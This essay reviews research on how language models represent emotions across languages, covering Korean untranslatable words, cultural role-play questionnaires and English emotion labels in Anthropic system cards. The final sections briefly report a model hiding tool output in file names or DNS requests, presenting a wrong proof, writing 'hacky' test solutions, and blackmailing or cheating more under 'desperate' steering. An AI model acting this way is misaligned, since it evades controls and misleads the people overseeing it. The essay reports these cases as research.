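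The paper names only two gap words from its own sets, the two that the classifier missed. One was "lovesick", perhaps because the model handles it as a compound of two familiar words. The other was *gigomanjanghada*, which can mean being enraged or being in one's glory. Only one of these senses lacks an English equivalent, and the sentence "I am X" doesn't show which is meant.

Low scores may have other causes. A rare word may have a poor embedding, which would place it far from its neighbours whether or not it was a gap. Even for ordinary words, the nearest neighbour was the correct translation only about 40% of the time in the best type of space. Comparing gap words with equally rare ordinary words would help to separate these explanations. The researchers also sharpened the contrast by leaving out words with several equivalents, such as *uulhata*, which fall between a clean match and a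 gap.

The results cover only Korean and English adjectives. The models had roughly two to eight billion parameters and were trained only on those two languages, so a large model trained on dozens of languages might behave differently. Within these limits, the evidence suggests that the models don't simply give a Korean word without an English equivalent the same representation as the nearest English word.

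### *Jeong* and *han* in conversation

The two Korean emotion words that writers most often call untranslatable, *jeong* and *han*, are nouns, so this search excludes them. *Jeong* is a lasting affection that grows out of closeness and shared experience. *Han* is unresolved resentment and grief, often connected with Korea's history. *Multilingual, Not Multicultural* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of both, which Jung and colleagues cite as evidence that English-centred models respond badly to situations involving Korean gap words.

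Lee and colleagues adapted 1,280 conversations from an English collection about emotional situations. They replaced Disney World with a Korean amusement park, and a wish for lots of birthday presents with a question about whether the person had eaten seaweed soup, a Korean birthday tradition. They dropped conversations that made little sense in Korea, such as one about owning a gun. Then they wrote 80 new conversations, 40 about *jeong* and 40 about *han*.

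Lee and colleagues asked five models to choose the emotion in each conversation from a list of 34 labels. When the list gave no definitions for *jeong* and *han*, the models almost never chose them. Adding definitions helped, and Korean ones helped more than English ones, but accuracy peaked at 17.7% for *jeong* and 13.5% for *han*. The researchers conclude that the models were matching words and did not understand the concepts.

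This conclusion goes too far. The models averaged only 29% on the whole Korean set, so they were bad at the task overall. Most of the other conversations allowed several correct labels, but those about *jeong* and *han* had only one. A model that answered "caring" for a conversation about *jeong* was therefore marked wrong, even though *jeong* involves caring. Choosing a more familiar label from a list doesn't show that a model lacks the concept of *jeong*. Asking the models to explain *jeong*, or to tell it apart from ordinary affection, would have been a better test.

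Four Korean raters scored the models' replies on the whole Korean set, but Lee and colleagues do not report separate scores for *jeong* and *han*, so the results don't show how well models respond to those two words in particular. EXAONE, a Korean-centred model, scored 3.71 out of 5 on cultural appropriateness. Three models of similar size scored lower: Meta's Llama 3.1 (2.94), the Chinese model Qwen2 (2.14) and Mistral (2.04). Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to EXAONE's Korean training data, not to better Korean alone. But their definition of cultural appropriateness included correct grammar, and EXAONE beat the other three on all five of their measures, so it may just write better Korean. The highest score, 4.64, went to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that is not specialised in Korean. All these models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

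### Categories that nobody looks for

A model's failure to name an emotion is weak evidence that it doesn't represent the emotion. Iyer and colleagues found that even in English, the six larger models chose the right label from the complete GoEmotions list only 21% to 27% of the time, but simple probes recovered much of the detailed emotion information from their activations. Probes need labelled examples, however, so GoEmotions can't be used to train one for "preposterous", a label that none of its comments has.

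The method of Sofroniew and colleagues has the same limitation. A model might distinguish *taptaphada* from frustration and act differently in the two cases, but researchers who start with 171 English words won't build a vector for it, so their results would look the same whether or not the model represented it separately. English concepts can be left out too, as "concerned" was. But an English-speaking researcher can easily notice that omission, while noticing that *taptaphada* is missing takes someone who knows Korean.

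Researchers could test how much this matters. They could ask Korean writers for stories about people who feel *taptaphada*, build a vector from them and try to reconstruct it as a weighted sum of the 171 English vectors:

*v*(taptaphada) = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + ... + *w*₁₇₁*v*₁₇₁ + *e*

where each *w* is a weight and *e* is whatever the English vectors can't reproduce. If the sum is nearly exact, with large weights for "frustrated" and "stuck", for example, then the English list lacks a name for the state but not the means to describe it. If *e* is large and steering with it alone changes what the model does, the list has missed something that affects behaviour.

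Some of *e* would come from the stories being in Korean or from their writers' habits, so the researchers would need to repeat the procedure with Korean stories about an emotion that English names but the list omits, such as disappointment. If *taptaphada* left no more unexplained than disappointment did, its lack of an English equivalent would make little difference inside the model.

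## Pride, shame and friendliness in models given a cultural role

Americans and Japanese can translate "pride" for each other fairly easily and still disagree about whether someone who has passed an exam should look proud in front of the family. Psychologists call such expectations display rules. A language model that learned most of its emotion words from English text could also have learned American display rules. To test this, researchers have told models to answer as a person from a particular country and compared the answers with those of real people. The models' answers did not follow American norms or those of any other culture.

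### Pride and shame in the United States and Japan

*Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2023) draws on psychological research suggesting that Americans show pride openly while Japanese people tend to hold it back, and that Japanese people accept shame more readily. The researchers expected a model that had learned these differences to give "I am proud" higher valence and arousal in English than in Japanese, and "I am ashamed" lower valence in English.

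The researchers tested the embeddings of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model for analysing text. English pride came out slightly more pleasant than Japanese pride, and English shame slightly more unpleasant than Japanese shame, but English pride did not have higher arousal. They called the result inconclusive.

Havaldar and colleagues found clearer signs that English influences the other languages. They machine-translated 271 English emotion words into Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, and measured how far apart the emotions were in each language. The Japanese and English distances were almost uncorrelated (0.055) in models trained on a single language, but had a correlation of 0.485 in the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa. They concluded that multilingual training anchors other languages to English. However, Harrasse and colleagues found that languages also share features in a model trained without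 English.

They also questioned chat models and concluded that these reflect Western norms even when answering in other languages. They asked GPT-4, for example, how it would feel about confronting a friend in the friend's home. When told in English that it lived in Japan, it said it would be nervous. When asked in Japanese, it expected a fun and exciting way to deepen the friendship, which an annotator marked as culturally inappropriate. But the Japanese question used *taiketsu*, a word that also suits a match between rivals, so the model may have taken the question to be about a video game. Its answer may be due more to the translation of "confront" than to its grasp of Japanese norms. All these models are now old, and the study is mainly of historical interest.

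### Engaging and disengaging emotions

Pride and shame differ in valence, and cultural psychologists also class shame as a socially engaging emotion and pride as a disengaging one. Engaging emotions connect people and include friendly feelings and closeness, as well as guilt and shame, which people feel when they have let others down and which move them to repair the relationship. Disengaging emotions involve asserting oneself. They include pride and self-esteem, which people feel when they reach a goal, and anger and frustration, which they feel when something stops them.

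The psychologists Kitayama, Mesquita and Karasawa used this distinction to compare Japan with the United States in *Cultural affordances and emotional experience* (2006). A textbook chapter, Penn State's *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, describes one of their studies. For two weeks, participants chose the most emotional episode of each day and rated how strongly they had felt 27 emotions. Americans felt pride and similar emotions more strongly than friendly ones, and Japanese participants the reverse. Both groups felt anger and frustration more strongly than guilt and shame, but the gap was larger for Americans. The groups did not differ in how strongly they felt engaging emotions, so the Americans were no less friendly than the Japanese, just prouder and angrier. (The textbook objects that friendliness is more like a personality trait than an emotion.)

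Cristina Salvador and colleagues extended the comparison to Latin America in *Emotionally expressive interdependence in Latin America* (2024). Their first study had 598 participants: 198 European Americans, 197 Mexicans and 203 Chileans. Participants imagined doing well or badly in an exam, and hearing good or bad news about friends or family. They rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express each of 12 emotions while discussing the situation with friends and family. The European Americans were over ten years older on average than the Latin Americans, but the researchers found no significant effect of age.

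Overall, Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and European Americans did the reverse. But among positive emotions, both groups expressed engaging ones, such as friendliness, more strongly than disengaging ones, such as pride. Among negative emotions, both expressed the disengaging ones more strongly. The groups differed in the size of the gaps, as these invented ratings illustrate.

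| | European Americans | Latin Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Friendliness and closeness | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Pride and self-esteem | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Guilt and shame | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Anger and frustration | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Average, engaging | 3.0 | 3.55 |
| Average, disengaging | 3.2 | 3.35 |

A second study, of about 550 people, added Colombian and Japanese participants. The University of Michigan's *Emotional expression is about fostering connections, not asserting individuality* (2023) reports that the Japanese participants expressed positive emotions less than the others did, but guilt and shame more.

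Researchers disagree about what the Latin American pattern means. According to *Compassion in Mexico and the United States*, some think that Latin American societies are collectivist but encourage independent selves that focus on expressing emotion. Differences in method may contribute to the disagreement. Science News' *Latin America defies cultural theories based on East-West comparisons* reports that Salvador's group used imagined situations, while another team asked explicit questions. Only the ratings matter for a comparison with models, though in them people report what they would express, not what they actually do.

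### Six models answer the questionnaire

In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, including Salvador, put the questions from her study to six language models in the same wording. The researchers told each model to imagine that it could feel emotions and to answer as a white American, a Mexican or a Chilean. Each model rated every emotion in every situation 190 times. As in the human study, the Mexican and Chilean questions were in Spanish.

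The models were DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Phi 4, Mistral 7B, Qwen 3 and a small OpenAI model. The last is listed as GPT-4o mini in the main text but as o4-mini in an appendix, where it is described as a reasoning model, which fits only o4-mini. The researchers call all six frontier models, but the models date from 2024 and 2025, newer ones have since overtaken them, and Mistral 7B was small even then.

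The table shows how many of the six models reproduced each finding from the human study. The last column is from a second run, in which the Mexican and Chilean questions were in English.

| Finding in people | Spanish prompts | English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Latin Americans express engaging emotions more than disengaging ones | 6 | 6 |
| European Americans express disengaging emotions more than engaging ones | 0 | 0 |
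| Among positive emotions, people express engaging ones more | 6 | 6 |
| This gap is larger for Latin Americans | 0 | 4 |
| Among negative emotions, people express disengaging ones more | 5 | 5 |
| This gap is larger for European Americans | 2 | 4 |
| Latin Americans are more expressive overall | 2 | 5 |
| People express positive emotions more than negative ones | 6 | 6 |

(The paper also gives each model a total score, but the totals for Phi and Qwen don't match the individual results, which are the basis of this table.)

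All six models got the European Americans wrong, although they presumably had more text by and about them than about Mexicans or Chileans. Most models ordered the positive emotions correctly among themselves, and likewise the negative ones. The models went wrong mainly by exaggerating friendliness. If a model gave the European Americans in the invented example 5.2 instead of 3.8 for friendliness and closeness, and left the other ratings alone, their engaging average would rise to 3.7, above the disengaging average of 3.2. In all six models, positive engaging emotions exceeded negative engaging ones by more than they did in people. In every model except Qwen, the American role expressed engaging emotions more strongly than the Latin American roles did.

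The models' answers fit the Latin Americans better, but only in direction. Latin Americans in the human study expressed closeness and friendliness especially when something bad had happened to others. The models favoured engaging emotions whichever nationality they were playing, so matching the Latin Americans may not have required any knowledge of Latin America.

One of the paper's tables lists anger as an engaging emotion and guilt as a disengaging one, which casts some doubt on the results. An appendix correctly lists them the other way round. The abstract of *Cultural affordances and emotional experience* gives guilt as an example of an engaging emotion and anger of a disengaging one, and the University of Michigan's account of Salvador's study also describes guilt and shame as engaging. If the researchers had used the table's grouping in their calculations, the results for negative emotions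 would mean little. In the invented example, both negative groups would average 2.5 for European Americans, with no gap between them. But Bhattacharyya and colleagues recovered the gap when they ran the same calculations on the human data, and they treat guilt as engaging when they discuss the models' answers. The mistake is therefore probably confined to the table.

The models also varied much less than people did. The researchers measured this with

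*N* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is the share of answers that gave rating *i*. If all six ratings are equally common, *N* is 6, and if half the answers are 5 and half are 6, *N* is 2. For people it was 4.94 in the United States and 5.26 in Mexico and Chile, and for the models it averaged 2.79, 3.3 and 3.23. This comparison is a little unfair, because 200 people are 200 different people, while a model that answers 190 times is playing the same briefly described person each time. Uniform answers also make tiny differences statistically significant, so the table's counts show the direction of a difference but not whether it was large.

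Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not solve the problem. Qwen's answers became much more varied but matched people's answers less closely.

The researchers also had the models choose between two options instead of rating each one. Five of the six still preferred engaging emotions in the American role, though the OpenAI model and DeepSeek did so only about 55% of the time. When asked whether an American or a Latin American would be more expressive, four models chose the Latin American more than half the time. Qwen did so 2% of the time and Mistral 14%, although they were the only two models that had rated Latin Americans as more expressive. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that some models have information about Latin American expressiveness that rating questions don't elicit. The reversals in Qwen and Mistral suggest instead that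 the answers depend heavily on the form of the question.

### English, Spanish and Chinese prompts

The models' answers matched the human results better when the questions for the Mexican and Chilean roles were in English. Bhattacharyya and colleagues infer that models have learned more about Latin American culture from English than from Spanish. This is possible, since models seem to rely partly on English even when they work in other languages.

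There is a simpler possibility. All of the improvement was in comparisons between the two groups, and in the first run those compared answers to English questions with answers to Spanish ones. If models simply give higher ratings in English, the American role would look more expressive for that reason alone, and asking everyone in English would remove the advantage. (The comparisons within a group had little or no room to improve, so their stability is not evidence for either explanation.)

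*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also found such a habit with English and Chinese. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 in both languages, with 100 answers for each combination. In one task, the models rated how often they would ideally like to feel various emotions. In earlier studies of people, Americans gave higher ideal ratings to excited feelings and Chinese participants to calm ones. Asking in English raised the models' average for excited feelings from 4.12 to 4.52, as one might expect, but it also raised the average for calm feelings from 4.72 to 4.93. The models also used more words of both kinds in English when they described their ideal state freely. When asked in English, ERNIE gave calm feelings the maximum score of 5 in every run.

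The developer's country did not predict the models' ratings any better. ERNIE rated excited feelings higher than GPT-4o did (4.65 against 4.00), whereas American people rate them higher than Chinese people do. Images followed the human pattern more closely. When asked for an image of success, OpenAI's image model produced more excited scenes and fewer calm ones than Baidu's. With one company per country, though, these differences may have nothing to do with nationality.

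Hu and colleagues call the overall pattern "machine culture", meaning regularities that come from a model's training and not beliefs or values. The name slightly overstates results that are mainly inconsistent. Still, the finding about English is useful because it suggests that asking in English makes models more enthusiastic about pleasant feelings in general, without making them more American. Bhattacharyya and colleagues could test whether this also holds for English and Spanish by asking the questions for the European American role in Spanish.

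Translation may also affect the ratings. The questions are about how strongly someone would express an emotion, but the English version uses "ashamed" and the Spanish version uses *vergüenza*, which also covers embarrassment. English and Spanish speakers can therefore give different ratings even if they have the same display rules. This affects comparisons between people as much as comparisons between models.

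### Who writes and who interprets

A model can also misrepresent a culture when it interprets someone else's emotion. Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, separated the country of the person who describes an event from the country of the person who interprets it. They used a 1990s survey in which students around the world described events that had made them feel joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame or guilt. They took 350 events from each of 15 countries, all in English translation. Six models played each of the 15 nationalities in turn and chose which of the seven emotions they would feel. An answer was correct if it matched the emotion the student had reported.

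The writer's country affected accuracy more than the nationality the model was playing. Events from China and Zambia were hard in every role, and GPT-4o averaged about 62% on them, compared with about 75% over all countries. Playing someone from the writer's country helped only sometimes. GPT-4o was right about 81% of Austrian events when it played an Austrian, but Mistral did slightly better on Chinese events as a Brazilian (48%) than as a Chinese person (45%).

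The models often confused guilt with shame and anger with disgust. Yucatec Maya has no separate words for anger and disgust. Confusing guilt with shame would not affect the comparison of engaging and disengaging emotions, since both are engaging. Turdubaeva and Lee relate this confusion to research suggesting that guilt and shame are often intertwined in collectivist societies such as China.

The study's results don't establish that Chinese or Zambian emotions are harder for models to understand. Translating the stories may have lost more meaning for some countries than for others, and the seven categories were fixed in advance. The study also didn't ask people from the 15 countries to interpret the same stories, so it is unclear whether a Chinese reader would have done better than an Austrian one. It does suggest that telling a model its nationality has little effect on how accurately it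 labels emotions, which is a reason not to expect too much of the American and Mexican roles either.

### Assistant training as an explanation

The exaggerated friendliness sounds like a chatbot. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and further training favours the kind they prefer. People may prefer a warm answer to an angry or boastful one, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues mention as a possible reason for the models' preference for positive engaging emotions. Hu and colleagues more confidently attribute the uniformly high ratings to a "service persona" that such training produces and that hides cultural differences.

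Neither group tested this explanation, because neither compared a model before and after assistant training. Sofroniew and colleagues made this comparison with Claude and found that its emotion readings shifted, but they did not study cultural roles.

One result doesn't fit the explanation well. When the six models played a European American who had done badly on a test, they gave every positive emotion the same rating in all 190 runs, so closeness scored no higher than pride. People still expressed more closeness than pride, presumably because they were imagining a conversation with friends and family. One would expect an assistant trained to be warm to do the same. The models seem to have ruled out all positive emotions because the news was bad, which looks more like matching an emotion's valence to the event's than like friendliness.

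Bhattacharyya and colleagues also suggest that models may mistake the traits European Americans consider desirable for the emotions they express. Americans may write often about the value of friendship and still show their pride and anger at home. If so, the models' friendliness comes from the training text and should be present before assistant training.

Mistral 7B would be convenient for testing these explanations because its developer also published a version without assistant training. That version continues text instead of following instructions, so researchers would have to present the questionnaire as a partly completed form. If it reproduced the European American pattern and the assistant version did not, assistant training would be the likely cause of the difference. If both versions were too friendly, the training text would be the more likely cause. A result from one small 2024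 model would be weak evidence about current assistants, so researchers would need to repeat the test on newer models available in both versions.

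## Whether English labels turn one culture's categories into natural kinds

Researchers who study cultural roles tell a model which nationality to play. When developers report on a model's own emotion-like states, they simply use English words. Wierzbicka objected to the same habit among psychologists, and Barrett doubted that the English categories are natural kinds. Their points combine into an argument about AI:

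1. Languages divide the emotions differently.
2. Language models, and the studies of them, rely mainly on English.
3. Anyone who calls a model's state "fear" implies that fear is a category found in nature.
4. The label therefore carries one culture's emotion taxonomy over to the model as if it were natural.

Wierzbicka and Barrett were writing about people. The version about models is a reconstruction, and they might not accept every step of it.

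### Variation between languages

There is good evidence that languages group emotions differently in their vocabulary. Jackson and colleagues compared 20 language families and found that they agreed only slightly more than chance predicts on how to group emotion meanings. But the differences are mostly in where the boundaries between words fall, since bilingual speakers found at least one equivalent for nearly all the Korean and English emotion words they checked.

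The psychologist James Russell also reached a mixed verdict in *Culture and the Categorization of Emotions* (1991), a review of research on emotion vocabularies, facial expressions and judgements of similarity. He discussed the idea that an emotion concept is a script, a typical sequence of events, and that cultures share some parts of a script but not others. This idea fits "anger" and Ifaluk *song* quite well. Both scripts begin with something unwelcome and may lead to a confrontation, but only *song* requires that somebody has broken a rule or violated a shared value.

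Variation across languages doesn't show that the English categories are unnatural. Languages also divide plants differently, but that doesn't mean oaks exist only by convention. The case against the English categories therefore needs evidence from outside linguistics, which Barrett tried to provide in *Are Emotions Natural Kinds?* (2006). She reasoned that if anger were a natural kind, cases of anger should share a recognisable pattern of changes in the face, voice, body and brain, and she found the evidence for such patterns weak. Her opponents dispute this, and until the question is settled, critics can say that using English labels rests on an unproven assumption, but not that the assumption is false.

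### English in the models and in the research

The second premise contains two claims, and the one about research is mostly true. Anthropic's 171 words and the 27 labels of GoEmotions are English. The Korean dataset KOTE and the comparison of English and Chinese features are exceptions.

The claim about models is harder to assess. Llama 2 was trained mostly on English text, but small models trained without any English also developed shared features. Developers of newer models often publish less about their data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the training data as a mix of public, private and synthetic text but does not give the proportion of English. It adds that the model's output quality varies by language.

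A small detail in the study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also suggests that languages share representations. Sofroniew and colleagues listed the five tokens that each of twelve emotion vectors made most likely. The five for "surprised" included 震, a Chinese character that means "shake" and appears in words for shock. Because the vector was built from English stories, this shows that the model connects the two languages, but not which culture's distinctions between emotions shape the connection.

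The more a model relies on English, the less an English label distorts its emotion concepts. If the model learned those concepts from English text, English words are the obvious words for them, just as describing a model trained only on Ifaluk conversations would require *song*. If the model relies on English only a little, the complaint about English labels is mainly about the researchers, who could have chosen other words.

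### Emotion words in Anthropic's system cards

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic assessed the model's possible welfare, meaning whether things can go well or badly for it. Anthropic used the same kind of vectors as Sofroniew and colleagues.

The emotion words vary with the measurement. For 450 questions about the model's own circumstances, such as how it feels about a conversation ending, the researchers grouped the vectors into sadness, tranquility, urgency, joy, anger and fear. For the answers, they used vulnerability, depression, desperation and happiness, along with valence and arousal. Elsewhere they report single words, including "awestruck", "infatuated", "resigned", "docile", "frustrated" and "sorry". Anthropic uses the more careful phrase "apparent affect" for what the model writes, and defines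 it as behaviour people would associate with emotional states in a human.

Anthropic repeats the caveats from the study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the vectors respond to any character's emotions and don't record a lasting state. It also doesn't treat the readings as evidence about subjective experience "in either direction", and says it would probably be a mistake to interpret them the way one would a person's emotions, even if the model had moral status. These caveats are serious, but none is about the labels being in English.

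Later documents sometimes use more general terms. In the summary of a shorter assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described the model's "affect" and its "sentiment" towards its circumstances. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had graders rate training transcripts for valence and arousal, but it also counted episodes of "frustration and anxiety".

Emotion labels have spread to studies of how AI agents treat each other. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested five models from different developers and found that Claude Opus 4.8 was the most likely to support another agent that "expressed distress". They call the question of whether models have welfare interests "uncertain and contested". In their experiments, "distress" describes a message that another agent receives and acts on, so it matters less whether the sender feels anything.

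A case in the Mythos Preview card shows how a label can go wrong even when translation isn't the problem. In what Anthropic calls "answer thrashing", the model sometimes tries to write one word during training, writes another, notices the mistake and then keeps repeating it. Averaged over 40 examples, the readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" jumped at the first wrong answer and stayed high until the model recovered, while those for "safe", "content" and "calm" fell.

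"Outraged" suits the angry text that the model writes in such cases, but "stubborn" doesn't suit the situation, because a stubborn person refuses to change course and the model is trying to change course and failing. The vector may be responding to repetition in the face of correction, which would be common in stories about stubborn characters. English has a better word, "stuck", which is also on the list of 171, but Anthropic singles out three other words.

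### What a label implies

The third premise, that the label implies a natural kind, is the weakest. Writing "widowed" on a medical form doesn't imply that widows are a natural kind like gold. Sofroniew and colleagues define functional emotions by behaviour modelled on humans and by the representations behind it, so a reader can accept their definition and still believe that "fear" is as conventional a category as "weed".

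The premise can be restated as a claim about readers: perhaps people who read that a model is "desperate" assume that the word names one inner condition, the same in Claude as in a tenant facing eviction. This is plausible and would explain why Anthropic adds so many caveats, but it needs evidence. A survey could give some readers the English word and others a description of what activates the vector, then ask both groups what they think the model will do and whether anyone should feel sorry for it.

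The question also applies to inferences drawn from emotion labels. Anthropic suggests that it may sometimes be practical to reason about models as if they had emotions. For example, it suggests that teaching a model not to associate failing software tests with desperation might make it write fewer "hacky" solutions. Desperate people cut corners, so a model might too. This reasoning assumes that the category "desperation" supports predictions about both people and models. Desperation needn't be a natural kind for that to be true, since "married person" isn't one and also supports predictions. The assumption could still be wrong, but experiments can test it.

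*Functional Emotion Without Character* offers a way to judge such tests, using four conditions that two philosophers proposed for attributing beliefs to language models. Accuracy means that the representation is right where the model should be expected to be right. Coherence means, among other things, that the representation survives rephrasing. Uniformity means that one method of reading it works across subjects. Use means that it affects what the model does. For emotions, the paper considers use the best supported condition, coherence only partly supported and uniformity not yet established. Accuracy has no direct counterpart, because an emotion may or may not suit a situation but has no fact to be correct about.

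Coherence is the condition that matters most for the language question, because translation is a demanding kind of rephrasing. When Anthropic rewrote 90 of its questions about Mythos Preview's circumstances with a more positive slant, the sadness reading fell from 0.014 to 0.007, a small change in English compared with the reading of 0.043 when users expressed distress. Asking the same questions in Korean would show whether the reading depends on the language of the questions, and using vectors built from Korean stories would show whether it depends on the language of the emotion categories. If the readings changed a great deal, "sadness" would be a label for how the model handles English text, and predictions from it would be unreliable in other languages.

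With the third premise rewritten this way, the argument reaches the more modest conclusion that English labels carry over expectations about how people behave, and that researchers need to check each expectation separately.

### Words vary but emotions do not

Defenders of basic emotions, such as Ekman and Plutchik, would say that the argument gives too much weight to vocabulary. In their view, evolution gave all people a small set of emotions, which languages name more or less precisely. If "fear" names a natural kind, treating it as one does no harm, whichever language the word comes from.

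This reply is hard to extend to models because the theory defines a basic emotion as an evolved response that involves the face, the body and a readiness to act. A language model has no body and no evolutionary history. If fear is such a response, a direction in a model's activations that makes frightened text more likely is not an instance of fear. The reply therefore gives researchers less reason to apply English emotion words to machines than to people. It also covers only a few of Anthropic's labels, as "infatuated" and "docile" aren't on the usual lists of basic emotions.

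### English words for English concepts

A more promising reply is that "desperate" fits precisely because it is an English category. The model learned from English text what desperate characters do, so the English word describes what it learned. Sofroniew and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that models learn culturally and linguistically grounded concepts, but they use it to explain why the vectors match human ratings, not to answer a charge of cultural bias.

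The best objection is that researchers may choose the wrong English word for a concept even if the model learned it from English. They read "listless" and "sullen" as concern because "concerned" wasn't on their list, and "stubborn" describes a model that can't stop. A defender can fairly answer that these examples show poor word choice rather than a problem with English, but then someone has to check each label against the model's behaviour before relying on it.

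The reply is also weaker for models trained on many languages and then trained further as assistants. Their concept of desperation may no longer quite match an English novelist's, and an English dictionary cannot settle whether it does. The reply also does not help Korean readers of a translated system card, who will understand the label through the Korean word the translator chose.

### Valence and arousal alone

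Researchers could drop emotion categories and report only how pleasant or unpleasant, and how calm or aroused, a state appears to be. Russell is the psychologist most closely associated with this two-dimensional approach, and Barrett holds that pleasure, displeasure and arousal are what researchers can reliably measure in the body. Jackson and colleagues' result offers some support, since these two dimensions predicted how all 20 language families group emotion meanings.

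Anthropic's data on task preferences also support this reply. The Mythos Preview card reports emotion readings for 3,600 tasks and compares them with how strongly each model preferred each task. For Claude Opus 4.6, the readings that best predicted a preferred task were "surprised" and "enraged", each with a correlation of 0.44. Taken literally, the second label would imply that the model likes tasks that enrage it.

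These results make more sense in terms of the dimensions of arousal and valence. Arousal correlated with preference at 0.35 to 0.43 in all four models tested, while valence correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. Anthropic concludes that the models represent heightened engagement, and not necessarily pleasure, on tasks they prefer.

However, two dimensions lose most of the distinctions people care about. *Functional Emotion Without Character* lists pairs of emotions that differ in other ways. Anger responds to a slight against oneself, while indignation responds to the violation of a norm. Guilt, unlike embarrassment, doesn't need an audience, and fear, unlike anxiety, has a definite, present threat.

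The paper proposes that a vocabulary should separate any two states that competent speakers separate, and that failing to do so is a reason to extend it. The rule is sensible, but its result depends on which language the speakers use. Ifaluk speakers would insist on a dimension that separates *song* from *ngush*, the feeling of having to obey a valid but inconvenient rule, and Korean speakers might ask for one that separates *taptaphada* from frustration. Applied to enough languages, the rule would produce a much longer list than the paper's seven families of dimensions, with no obvious stopping point.

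Averages on two scales can also hide rare events. Claude Opus 5's training transcripts had a mean valence of 4.17 and a mean arousal of 4.01, on scales from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral. In one transcript, the model changed its answer to a probability problem 30 times and typed "ARGH ARGH ARGH". Such high distress never appeared in more than about 0.2% of transcripts. Even if all of those had received the lowest possible valence, the mean would have fallen by only about 0.006 (0.002 × 3.17). For comparison, the gap between Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was 0.07.

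The language problem also affects the dimensions to some extent. "Arousal" is a technical term in English, and in the survey that compared English and Japanese reports of emotional experience, arousal hardly correlated.

### Definitions in semantic primes

Researchers could also follow Wierzbicka and replace the English label with a definition in semantic primes, which readers in other languages can examine line by line.

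The method is hard to apply to a model because Wierzbicka's definition of "sad" begins by stating that the person feels something, while the term "functional emotions" is meant to leave open whether a model feels anything. Keeping that line makes a stronger claim than the English label did, but without it the definition is no longer an explication of an emotion word in the usual sense. The remaining lines, which give a typical thought and the behaviour that goes with it, may describe a functional emotion well, but the method was designed to explain what people mean.

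It is also uncertain whether anything inside a model corresponds to the primes, because steering with them worked on one small model but barely worked on a larger one.

### Categories found without labels

Another option is to use a sparse autoencoder or a clustering program to find the categories, instead of starting with a list of emotions. No school of thought defends this as an answer to Wierzbicka. The position draws on methods that Wu, Iyer and their colleagues used for other purposes.

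Someone still has to name what the program finds, and the names can bring back the same problem. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic's researchers examined sparse autoencoder features that were active when the model discussed its own situation, and gave them names such as "hidden struggle" and "fake smiles". The features were most active around passages where the model wrote about "performing contentment", and Anthropic says they don't obviously show more than a literal reflection of the text. A reader who saw only the names might conclude that the model hides its suffering.

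Another feature in the same card suggests a better practice, which is to describe the situation first and add emotion words second. The researchers describe this feature as active on intellectual tasks with many components, then note that its direction was closest to the vectors for "stimulated" and "inspired". It correlated with the model's task preferences at 0.47. Ifaluk speakers define their emotion words in much the same way, by situation. Such descriptions still use a human language, but words for concrete things vary less across languages than abstract words do, so less should change in translation.

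The method also isn't neutral before the naming starts, since the autoencoder's training text and the clustering program's settings both affect what it finds.

### Five descriptions of 847 failed commands

The longest example of the "desperate" vector in the Mythos Preview card comes from a run in which the model needed a tool to answer a simple question, but the tool returned no output. The model tried 847 times. The "frustrated" reading peaked early, after the first dozen or so commands had failed. "Desperate" rose gradually, then fluctuated as the model tried increasingly strange methods, such as hiding the output in file names or DNS requests. "Sorry" rose towards the end, while the model redrafted its apology for having no answer.

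A description in primes needs some construction. On the pattern of Wierzbicka's "sad", but without the claim about feeling, it could run as follows.

1. Something happens inside this thing.
2. Because of this, it does things like people do when they think like this:
3. "I want to do something. I did many things because of this, and it is the same as before."
4. "If I can't do it, something bad will happen."
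5. "Because of this, I want to do something now. Maybe it is something bad."

Each of the five descriptions leads to a different prediction.

| Description | What happened in the run | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Basic emotion | A form of fear, perhaps mixed with sadness | Steering with "afraid" has much the same effect as steering with "desperate", in a model trained on any language |
| English concept | What English writers associate with desperate people | The vector also responds to desperate users, and steering with it leads to risky or dishonest shortcuts |
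| Valence and arousal | A very unpleasant, stirred-up state | Any vector with the same valence and arousal, such as one for rage, has the same effect |
| Semantic primes | The thought that many attempts have failed and something bad will follow | Telling the model that nothing bad happens if it stops lowers the reading |
| No label | A direction that rises with repeated failure | More failures, higher readings, and nothing about other situations until someone tests them |

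The run is some evidence against using valence and arousal alone. "Frustrated" and "desperate" are both unpleasant and high in arousal, but one peaked early while the other was still rising. Since this was a single run, the difference might come from how extreme the two words are rather than from their meaning.

The prediction from English concepts does fairly well. In another run, someone asked the model to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The "desperate" reading rose as its attempts failed, dropped when it settled for a trivial special case, and rose again when it doubted that even this would work. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented a final proof, which was wrong. English readers will recognize the pattern of someone in trouble seizing on a bad solution and feeling better. Steering with the "desperate" vector also changes how often a model blackmails or cheats.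 The other descriptions fit this result but would not have led anyone to look for it.

However, readers can't tell from the English word whose desperation the vector responds to. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to choose the task that would be most helpful, the reading most strongly associated with its choices was "desperate", at 0.48, probably because the people who most need help are desperate. A high reading while the model works on such a task would be poor evidence about the model's own state.

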